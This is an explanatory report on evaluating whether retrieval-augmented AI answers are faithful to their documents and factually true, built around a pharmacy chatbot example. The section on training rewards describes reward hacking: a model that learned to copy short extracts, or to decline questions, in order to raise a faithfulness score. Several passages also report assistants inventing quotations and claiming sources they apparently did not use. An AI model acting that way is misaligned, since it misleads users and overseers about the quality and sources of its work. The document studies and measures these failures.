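The best-known public test of whether documents support an answer is FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) launched with 1,719 examples. Each example has an instruction, a document and a request, such as a request to summarise the document or answer a question about it. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind launches new AI fact checking benchmark*, the documents are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover fields such as finance, medicine and law.

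The judges first decide whether the response properly addresses the request. If it doesn't, it fails, even if everything in it is accurate. Otherwise, they check whether the document fully supports it. The original version used three judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and averaged their results. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* explains that a single judge might favour models from its own family.

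Google DeepMind called the result a "factuality score", but it measures whether the document supports the response, not truth. A single unsupported claim fails the whole response, however long it is, so the score differs from one based on the share of claims that are supported.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind added tests of other abilities. The search test gives every model the same web search tool and asks questions that often require several facts in sequence. The parametric test asks trivia questions that the model must answer from its weights alone. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested 15 models, including these:

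| Model | Grounding | Search | Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 60.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 73.2% | 30.6% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 75.3% | 58.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 74.8% | 57.1% |

A model's recall of facts is a poor predictor of how well it keeps to a document. Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled far fewer facts than Gemini 3 Pro but did equally well on grounding, while o3 had fairly good recall and the weakest grounding in the table. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) averages these three tests and one on images for its headline score, so Gemini 3 Pro came first overall even though its grounding score was about five points below its predecessor's. For an operator who supplies documents, the grounding score is the most relevant one.

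According to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, as of March 2026 GPT-5.2 had the highest score for grounding (76.17%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest scores for search (85.56%) and parametric knowledge (78.93%). Developers have released newer models since then.

### Faithful answers that leave things out

A model can get a perfect faithfulness score by making one safe claim and stopping. To detect this, an evaluator also needs the answer's coverage, which is the share of the relevant facts that it states. Suppose a customer's question has ten relevant facts, and each supported claim in the answers below states a different one:

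| Answer | Supported claims | Faithfulness | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Long | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Faithfulness is a kind of precision and coverage is a kind of recall, so F1 combines them as it does for classifiers. F1 is much higher for the long answer, which is reasonable for most questions. But the short answer is better if the long answer's one unsupported claim is a dangerous dose. F1 weights all facts equally, which is another reason to report contradictions separately.

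Coverage is hard to measure because few documents come with a full list of the relevant facts. In June 2026, Santillana got around this with data from Formula 1 motor racing. Software can work out every relevant fact about a pit stop, such as the lap, the change of tyres and the time gained. Santillana gave six models the race data and asked them to explain teams' decisions. These are the results in Portuguese:

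| Model | Faithfulness | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |

Grok was the most faithful model but covered only 46% of the relevant facts and had the lowest F1 score. Claude had the highest F1 score despite being the least faithful. The other five models scored so closely that their order means little, so the main result is Claude's much higher coverage.

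The 0.46 figure applies only to Portuguese. In English, Grok's coverage was 0.84 and its F1 was the highest of the six, although Claude was slightly more faithful. A content filter blocked 71 English cases for Grok and none for Claude, so the two models weren't judged on the same set. The rankings by faithfulness and by F1 still differed in all three languages.

Telling the models to include every fact they could support didn't solve the problem. Across five models in English, average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47. A more specific method is to check a draft, then tell the model which claims are wrong and which facts are missing. With this method, GPT-5.4 mini's faithfulness rose from 0.640 to 0.881, as measured by Santillana's simpler English checker.

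The pharmacy doesn't have race data, but a pharmacist could list the facts that a good answer to each test question should include. Ren's test questions came with such lists, written by physicians, and a partial mention of a fact earned half credit.

### When training rewards copying

Faithfulness becomes less reliable as a measure once developers train a model to raise it. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5-9B with a reward equal to the share of sentences that the passages supported. They also tried adding a penalty for drifting from the original model, or one for copying. The last column shows how often the answers contained the expected short answers:

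| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Average length | Declined to answer | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward and drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward and copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |

When trained with the reward alone, the model learned to copy a short extract. A copied sentence almost always counts as supported, whether or not it answers the question. Sentences the original model wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied, so copying was the easiest way to raise the score. When the researchers penalised copying, the model declined most questions or gave empty answers such as "The song was released".

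Pham and colleagues then changed the reward so that a sentence earned credit only if the model hadn't copied it, it added something to the question, and the passages supported it. They also compared each sentence with the others the model had written for that question, instead of giving a whole answer one score. Across their models and datasets, the error rate in the model's own sentences fell by a median of 38%, and the number of those sentences that were supported rose by a median of 46%.

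Copying is sometimes correct. The pharmacy's exception 4a allows doses only as quotations, so a copied sentence is the right response there if it answers the customer. It helps to track length, refusals and copied text alongside faithfulness, and a rise in faithfulness is suspect if answers also get shorter.

### Whether the model used the source it cites

A document can support a claim that the model didn't take from it. If the chatbot learned the 4,000 mg limit in training and cites a leaflet that happens to give the same figure, the citation is correct. But if the leaflet later changes to 3,000 mg, the chatbot may still answer 4,000 mg. None of the scores described so far would reveal this risk before the change, because they compare the finished answer with the text and don't test where the answer came from.

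In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily they could get small models to change their citations. They gave each model five passages and had it cite one after every sentence. They then copied four words from one of the model's sentences to the end of a passage it hadn't cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the claim that he played the Joker. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead.

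The citation moved for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan describe this as about one unfaithful citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions. The test does not support a claim that strong, because the model's original citation may have been right, as in the Ledger example. The result does show that a citation can depend on matching words, and that a correct citation is weak evidence that the model used the document.

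The study also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained by rewarding correct answers. Two moved their citations about as often as the model they were trained from, and one did so slightly more often. The study could detect only changes of about seven points or more, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

Another of their tests shows why such experiments need a control. They added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and the new answer cited that passage 79–90% of the time. Without the added words the figure was 100%, because they had chosen passages that were already cited, so the high rate is not evidence that the added words attracted citations.

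van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the same question with a relevant document and an irrelevant one, then copied some of the network's internal numbers from one run into the other to see which ones made a citation more or less likely. Much depended on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The numbers at the position of the answer itself mattered less than one would expect if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it.

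But the irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so matching names was enough to tell them from the relevant ones. A document about Uganda that doesn't name its capital would be a harder test. The model is also small and dates from 2024, so the result may not hold for current models.

Some systems add or correct citations after writing the answer. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that models usually cited the right document but often pointed to the wrong part of it, and that matching each citation to the closest passage helped a lot. Matching makes an answer easier to check, but it can't show where the model got a claim, because it happens after the model has written the claim.

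An agent's written reasoning gives a little more information. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a judge decide whether search agents' reasoning properly used what they had just retrieved. On one set of questions, two agents answered 48.0% and 46.8% of the questions correctly, but their reasoning passed this check 68.5% and 25.5% of the time. But a model can mention a passage in its reasoning without relying on it.

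The most direct test is to change the documents, much as an operator can test a classifier by editing its policy. If the pharmacy alters the limit in a test copy of the leaflet and the chatbot's answer changes to match, the chatbot used the leaflet.

Removing a document also tests whether an answer depends on it. Fischer and colleagues took 49 papers out of Munin's library, blocked its web access and repeated questions that depended on those papers. Running on Qwen3.8, Munin had answered 27 of the questions correctly with the papers available. Without them, it declined to answer 24 of those 27, still answered two correctly and got one wrong. Most of its correct answers therefore depended on the papers.

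### Testing with known-correct passages

When an answer fails, the model may have misused good passages, or the search may have supplied bad ones. To tell which, an operator can skip the search and put passages known to contain the answer in the prompt. Any remaining errors come from the model.

Suppose the pharmacy tests 200 questions, and 40 replies don't give the dose stated in the right leaflet. It then repeats the questions with the right section of the leaflet already in the prompt. Of those 40 replies, 12 still fail, and the other 160 still succeed. The search therefore caused 28 of the failures, and improving it can't fix the other 12.

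Ren did this with 2,989 questions for the Zanzibar system. Each model received the same passages, up to three per question, which a language model had rated as complete and specific. These are the shares of answers with a contradiction or unsupported addition, as found by Lynx and GPT-5 under three different prompts:

| Model | Original prompt | Prompt asking for concrete treatment | Same, with a set structure |
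|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 6.3% | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

The two Gemma models are small enough to run on the device. Ren chose Gemma 4 because it made about half as many errors as Gemma 3n, even though Gemma 3n covered more of the facts in the physicians' lists. The true error rates are probably higher, because Lynx seems to have missed many errors. When GPT-5's checks of passed answers are included, Gemma 4 still has the lower estimated error rate under the first two prompts, but Gemma 3n has the lower rate under the third, at 47.2% compared with 53.9% for Gemma 4. Each of these estimates relies on a sample of only 50 passed answers.

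The second prompt, which Ren deployed, shows that making answers more helpful can make them less faithful to their documents. In a separate test on cases written by Kenyan nurses, it cut the share of questions on which Gemma 4 only referred the patient elsewhere from 32.7% to 3.2%, and raised its coverage from 13.9% to 27.9%. But with the known-correct passages, the number of answers with unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55.

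Ren also tested whether better search would improve the model's answers. On the Kenyan cases, a new encoder raised the share of useful passages among the top three from 27.0% to 39.6%, but average coverage barely changed, from 12.5% to 12.6%. Coverage was higher, at 17.8%, when the model was given no passages.

The search could still affect individual answers. Ren asked about the same pregnant patient twice, describing her condition first as "severe nausea" and then as "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for it. The first search found a section on treatment, and the model named several drugs. The second found the definition of the condition and a student exercise, and the model recommended "an antiemetic" without naming one. A faithfulness score wouldn't reveal the problem, because the vague answer didn't go beyond the passages the search found. Repeating the second question with the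 treatment section in the prompt would show whether the search caused the vague answer.

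## Judging whether a supported answer is true

An answer can be faithful to its documents and still be false, as when the pharmacy's chatbot quotes an outdated leaflet. Supplying documents does guarantee a true answer, but only under two conditions:

*If the relevant statements in the documents are true, and the answer follows from them, then the answer is true.*

Meeting all the conditions guarantees that the answer is true, but the answer may still be true when one of them fails. For example, the model may have learned the current limit in training.

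### False, outdated and incomplete sources

Two field studies show how these conditions fail in practice. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists at public broadcasters checked chatbots' answers about the news. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI tools that search legal documents for lawyers.

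Some sources are unreliable from the start. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech website that the Czech army's secret service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. More often, a source was accurate when published but is now out of date. In a 2025 BBC test, Copilot cited a 2006 BBC article for its claim that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

A statement can also be right in general and wrong for the case at hand. Magesh and colleagues asked Ask Practical Law AI, a tool from Thomson Reuters, about people under domestic-violence restraining orders. Could the law stop them from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, a group of southern US states? The tool answered yes and cited an article that describes a federal ban. But the article goes on to explain that the Fifth Circuit's appeals court had ruled the ban unconstitutional. If the search supplied only the sentence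 about the ban, the model received a rule that didn't hold in those states. If it supplied both sentences, the model overlooked the exception. (The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024, after the test, so the same answer would probably be right today.)

When two documents disagree, at least one of them is wrong, unless they describe different dates or places. An answer that repeats either one can still pass a faithfulness check. Documents that agree can also be wrong, because several pages may have copied the same error. Gemini supported a claim about Elon Musk with a Wikipedia page that attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited one paywalled article in Le Monde. A reader might count Wikipedia, the media outlets and Le Monde as three sources, but the claim may come from only one of them.

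### Answers that don't follow from the text

Even true documents can lead to a false answer if the model draws the wrong conclusion from them. Many of the errors in both studies came from taking words out of their setting:

- Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, reported that a court had recognised players' property rights in the game Second Life. The court was only describing an announcement by the game's owner, which was the defendant.
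- Lexis+ AI, a competing tool from LexisNexis, described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land. It cited the very decision in which the state's Supreme Court struck that law down.
- Copilot presented a politician's praise of NATO, taken from an interview, as a fact.

In each case the words appear in the source, so a checker that only looks for matching text would pass the answer. A checker also has to determine who made the statement and whether the document presents it as true.

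Other answers go beyond what the text supports. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't. In May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current pope, although the same answer gave the date of his death.

An answer can be wrong even when it links to a real document. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". When Magesh and colleagues asked its tool for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, the tool linked to a real case that another judge had decided.

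### From faithfulness to factual accuracy

How much these failures matter depends on how common they are. Let s be the share of claims that the documents support, t the share of supported claims that are true, and u the share of unsupported claims that are true. Then

factual accuracy = s × t + (1 − s) × u

Suppose that the supplied documents support 95% of a model's answers, and that 90% of the supported answers and 50% of the unsupported answers are true. Faithfulness is then 0.95, but accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.88.

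Out of 1,000 claims, the documents support 950, of which 95 are false. Of the 50 unsupported claims, 25 are false. A reviewer who checks only the unsupported claims, because they seem the most suspicious, would therefore miss 95 of the 120 false claims, or 79%.

By the same formula, better documents that raised t from 0.90 to 0.95 would increase accuracy from 0.88 to about 0.93. Getting every claim supported would increase it only to 0.90, if t stayed the same.

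Making a model more faithful to its documents can reduce accuracy if the model's memory is more accurate than the documents. Suppose 70% of the claims supported by the documents are true (t = 0.70), as are 90% of the unsupported claims (u = 0.90). Raising the share of claims that are supported (s) from 0.80 to 0.95 then lowers accuracy from 0.74 to about 0.71. In practice, t and u will shift when s does, because an instruction to keep to the documents also changes which claims the model makes. An operator should measure s, t and u again after such a change.

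These percentages are shares of individual claims, and an answer with several claims is less likely to be entirely true. If each claim has an 88% chance of being true and errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has a 28% chance of being entirely true.

### Assistants answering news questions

The EBU and BBC study involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. In May and June 2025, each broadcaster asked the free versions of four assistants the same 30 questions, and some added local questions. Every question began with a request to use that broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

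Reviewers found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, such as missing links and sources that didn't support the claim, were the most common (31%), followed by inaccuracies (20%) and missing context (14%). Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations, including some quotations that the assistants had invented.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
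|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

All four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18–22% of answers, even though Gemini's sourcing was far worse than the others'. So an assistant's links are a poor guide to how often its answers are true.

The broadcasters' request may have made Gemini's sourcing look worse than it would in ordinary use. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to check, often naming the broadcaster without linking to it. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have named the broadcaster in response to the request without using it as a source. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results because they compete with the assistants for readers, and Canada's CBC/Radio-Canada is suing OpenAI over copyright.

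Accuracy depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll kept changing, so articles from different days gave different figures. A Finnish broadcaster noted that assistants often combined articles from different times into one misleading account.

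The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. In the BBC's own samples, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The samples were small, with only 362 answers in the first test and 237 in the second, and the methods differed slightly. The assistants have changed a lot since mid-2025, so the error rates are out of date, but the types of error are still worth testing for.

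### Legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues ran their tests between March and May 2024, so their results are dated. *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, an April 2026 article on the legal research website LLRX, advised caution because the study appears to cover older versions of the products. The study is still useful for its method of grading truth and support separately.

The researchers published their 202 questions before testing, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. They included bar exam questions, disputes between courts, recent changes in the law and questions with false premises. Lawyers and other experts graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it.

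Their standard for support is stricter than faithfulness, because the source must also be valid law for the question. An answer that accurately repeats an overruled decision would be perfectly faithful but would count as a hallucination under their standard.

Lexis+ AI gave correct answers with valid citations to 65% of the questions and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's tool did so for 41% and hallucinated on a third. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include an error. All the legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did when it had no documents.

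The researchers compared each hallucination with the documents the tool had retrieved, to find the likely causes. One answer can have several:

| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source didn't apply or was no longer valid | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error in reasoning from the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

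Most of Westlaw's hallucinations involved faulty reasoning, so better documents alone wouldn't have fixed them. Lexis+ AI's larger problem was finding and choosing sources. The percentages are estimates, because the researchers could see which documents each tool retrieved but not which parts reached the model.

### Google's AI Overviews

The AI start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays with its search results, for The New York Times in late 2025 and again in early 2026. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether each overview was correct, and its own detector to judge whether the linked pages supported each sentence. It then used hand-checked accuracy rates for both judges to estimate the true figures.

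The first two rows below are from The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, and the third follows from them:

| | With Gemini 2 | With Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers without full support from the linked pages | 37% | 56% |
| All answers that were both correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |

The overviews' answers became more accurate but less supported by the pages they linked to. A likely reason is that newer Gemini models retain more facts from training, as their higher scores for recalling facts suggest. The overviews may also have used pages that they didn't link to.

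These figures put limits on t and u if the formula is applied to whole answers. Out of 100 answers from Gemini 3, about 40 were correct and fully supported, 51 were correct without full support, and nine were wrong. If none of the wrong answers had full support, t was 100% and u was 85% (51 out of 60). If all nine had full support, t was 82% (40 out of 49) and u was 100%. Unsupported answers were therefore correct at least 85% of the time, compared with 50% in the earlier example, so an operator would be wrong to assume that most of them are false, even though a user can't check them from the links.

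Search Engine Land reports that the test used the questions from SimpleQA rather than a sample of real searches. Those questions have short, undisputed answers, unlike the news questions that caused the assistants the most trouble. Google objected that the study has "serious holes".

### When retrieval corrects an answer and when it spoils one

Retrieval usually improves accuracy. It did so in the original 2020 experiments, and the legal tools did better than GPT-4. But comparing averages doesn't show how many answers retrieval changes from right to wrong.

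In *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a small model answered questions from memory, and a second model revised the answers using three Wikipedia passages per question. On TriviaQA, which contains general-knowledge questions, 87% of the changes corrected a wrong answer. If the remaining 13% all turned a right answer into a wrong one, the net gain was 74 correct answers per 100 changes.

In one case, the first model was asked which James Bond film's title song Rita Coolidge sang, and it answered *North by Northwest*, which isn't a Bond film. The answer was corrected using a passage about the *Octopussy* soundtrack.

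In another case, the question was which Grand Slam tennis tournament Pete Sampras didn't win in the 20th century. The first model correctly answered the French Open. The search then found passages about Sampras's defeat at Wimbledon in 1996, and the second model changed the answer to Wimbledon. The passages were true, so removing false documents from the library wouldn't have prevented the error. They also contradicted the new answer, since one stated that 1996 was the only year from 1993 to 2000 in which Sampras failed to win Wimbledon.

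Among questions the model had the knowledge to answer, the revisions raised the share of correct answers by 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. In the eighth, one model's share on science questions fell by 2.3 points. Dong and colleagues suggest that poor passages may have caused the drop. An operator can run the same comparison by having the model answer each test question with and without documents, then counting how many answers change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

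### A policy against false medical claims

A policy normally defines the correct label by itself, but some policies refer to facts they don't contain. Suppose the pharmacy also runs a customer forum with this rule: "Remove posts that state a false maximum dose. Posts that mention a false dose in order to correct it are allowed."

| Post | Current limit | Violation? |
|---|---|---|
| "You can take 4,000 mg a day." | 4,000 mg | No |
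| "You can take 4,000 mg a day." | 3,000 mg | Yes |
| "Don't believe anyone who tells you 4,000 mg a day is safe." | 3,000 mg | No |
| "These tablets work better than any others." | 3,000 mg | No |

The first two rows have the same policy and post, but their labels differ because the limit changed. The fourth post may well be false, but it doesn't violate the policy because the rule covers only doses. The policy determines which falsehoods count as violations, and the facts determine whether a post contains one.

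*CoPE* deliberately left out such rules, avoiding criteria that require more information than the text provides, such as whether a claim is true. That was sensible for training, where every label had to follow from the policy and the post. But CoPE's scores are therefore no evidence of how well it would enforce the forum's rule.

Since the classifier may not know the current limit, the pharmacy can put a dated list of limits in the prompt and divide the work into steps:

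1. Find any maximum dose that the post states, and the medicine it refers to.
2. Compare the dose with the list, and record whether the list agrees with it, contradicts it or has no entry.
3. Apply the policy, including the exception for corrections.

Before this will work, the rule needs an instruction for claims that the list doesn't cover, since they aren't necessarily false. It also needs to specify which date counts, because a post from last year may have been true when written but could still mislead someone today.

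The pharmacy could also replace "false" in the rule with "contradicts the attached list". The label would then follow entirely from the supplied text, making verdicts more consistent and easier to test. But if the list is out of date, the classifier will remove a post that gives the true limit, and the removal will be correct under the rule. Whoever maintains the list becomes responsible for the facts. A removal notice should state that the post contradicts the pharmacy's list, not that it is false.

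Errors in the two parts of the task add up. If the classifier recognises 95% of the posts that the rule covers, and identifies 90% of the false doses among them by checking the list, it will catch about 86% of violations. An error in the list can do more damage than these figures suggest, because it affects every post about that medicine. To test both parts, the pharmacy can first change the rule but not the list, and then change a limit in the list but not the rule.

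### Choosing and dating sources

The most direct way to raise t is to choose better documents. Each one should have a record of its date, what it covers and whether anything has replaced it. For legal documents, that includes the court and the region where the decision applies. In one of the Stanford tests, a question was based on an old deadline for a type of lawsuit, and Lexis+ AI pointed out the mistake and cited the amended law.

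Checking a source's date isn't enough, because a new web page can repeat an old figure. Whether a source is suitable may also depend on the question. The Kremlin's website is a reasonable source for the Russian government's official position. But when Gemini used it and the Russian embassy in Ireland to answer how long Vladimir Putin had been president, the answer left out the two constitutional changes that had benefited him.

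Blocking whole websites may prevent few errors. According to The Decoder, Facebook was the second most common source in Google's AI Overviews. It appeared in 7% of incorrect answers and 5% of correct ones, so removing it could fix at most 7% of the errors.

The operator should do this filtering before the documents reach the model. Augenstein reports that, in tests on real evidence for disputed claims, models relied heavily on fact-checking articles, probably because these are direct and assertive. Whether a document referred to outside sources was only weakly related to how much the models used it. A confident page without references might therefore influence the answer as much as a careful one.

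Filtering citations can also hide an error. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and suppressed any to cases marked as overruled. If so, the filter left the false statement in place and removed the citation that could have alerted the reader. An operator should remove invalid documents before the model writes, not just delete their citations afterwards.

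### Checking independent sources

A second source helps only if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose two pages give the same limit, each page is right 90% of the time, and all wrong pages give the same wrong figure. The probability that the limit is right depends on whether one page copied the other:

| Relationship between the pages | Probability that the shared figure is right |
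|---|---|
| Independent | 98.8% |
| 50% chance that the second copied the first | 94.0% |
| The second certainly copied the first | 90.0% |

Adding ten more copies would leave the last figure at 90%, but a system that counts matching pages would become more confident without any new evidence.

A checker can find copies by following each page's references back to the original and looking for identical wording or the same unusual figure. For the pharmacy, the regulator's current notice is a better check than another website. The notice may not be independent of the leaflet, since both may rely on the manufacturer's data, but it will show whether the limit has changed.

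### Showing disagreement or declining to answer

If good sources still disagree, the answer can report both positions with their dates. For a changing death toll, the most accurate answer often gives a figure, its source and the day it applied. Models rarely do this reliably without instructions, since they often don't mention conflicts between the documents and information from their training.

Reporting a disagreement can mislead if one side has no authority. Lexis+ AI described the standard of proof for a type of employment claim as unsettled in one group of states, and cited courts on both sides. But the most recent decision was binding there, and the conflicting ones were older rulings from lower courts. The system has to identify which source has authority before it can tell a real dispute from a settled one.

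When no source settles the question, the system can abstain. The news assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. The EBU and BBC also cite NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that chatbots' refusal rate on news topics fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, after the chatbots began searching the web.

Abstaining improves accuracy only if the system tends to decline questions it would get wrong. Suppose 88 of 100 answers are correct. If the system withholds 20 answers, including eight of the 12 wrong ones, 76 of the remaining 80 are correct, or 95%. If it withholds 20 at random, accuracy stays at about 88%. The research tool Ask Practical Law AI declined or gave an answer without sources on 62% of the legal questions, yet only about half of its other answers were accurate.

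Abstaining also won't protect customers from an outdated leaflet, since the leaflet appears to answer the question.

### Having experts review a sample

Experts can measure the errors that the other remedies miss, but only if they check claims against something other than the supplied documents. A pharmacist who compares the chatbot's answers only with the leaflet is still measuring how faithful the answers are to the leaflet.

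It makes sense to sample supported and unsupported claims separately. Suppose a pharmacist checks 200 supported claims and finds that 180 are true, and checks 100 unsupported claims and finds that 50 are true. The estimate of t is 0.90, with a 95% margin of error of about four points, and the estimate of u is 0.50, with a margin of about ten. With s = 0.95, the estimated accuracy is 0.88. Its margin is also about four points, because only 5% of claims are unsupported. The pharmacist should therefore spend most of the time on supported claims.

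A sample gives a good estimate of common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If the pharmacist finds no dangerous doses in 200 claims, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The sample should include extra claims about doses, where errors would do more harm, and about recently changed facts, where errors are more likely. The pharmacist then has to weight the results so that these extra claims don't distort the overall estimate.

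Experts also disagree. When a fourth reviewer independently graded 48 answers from the legal study, their grades matched the originals 85.4% of the time. It is worth getting a second opinion on difficult cases, particularly if the operator is comparing two systems whose scores differ by only a few points.
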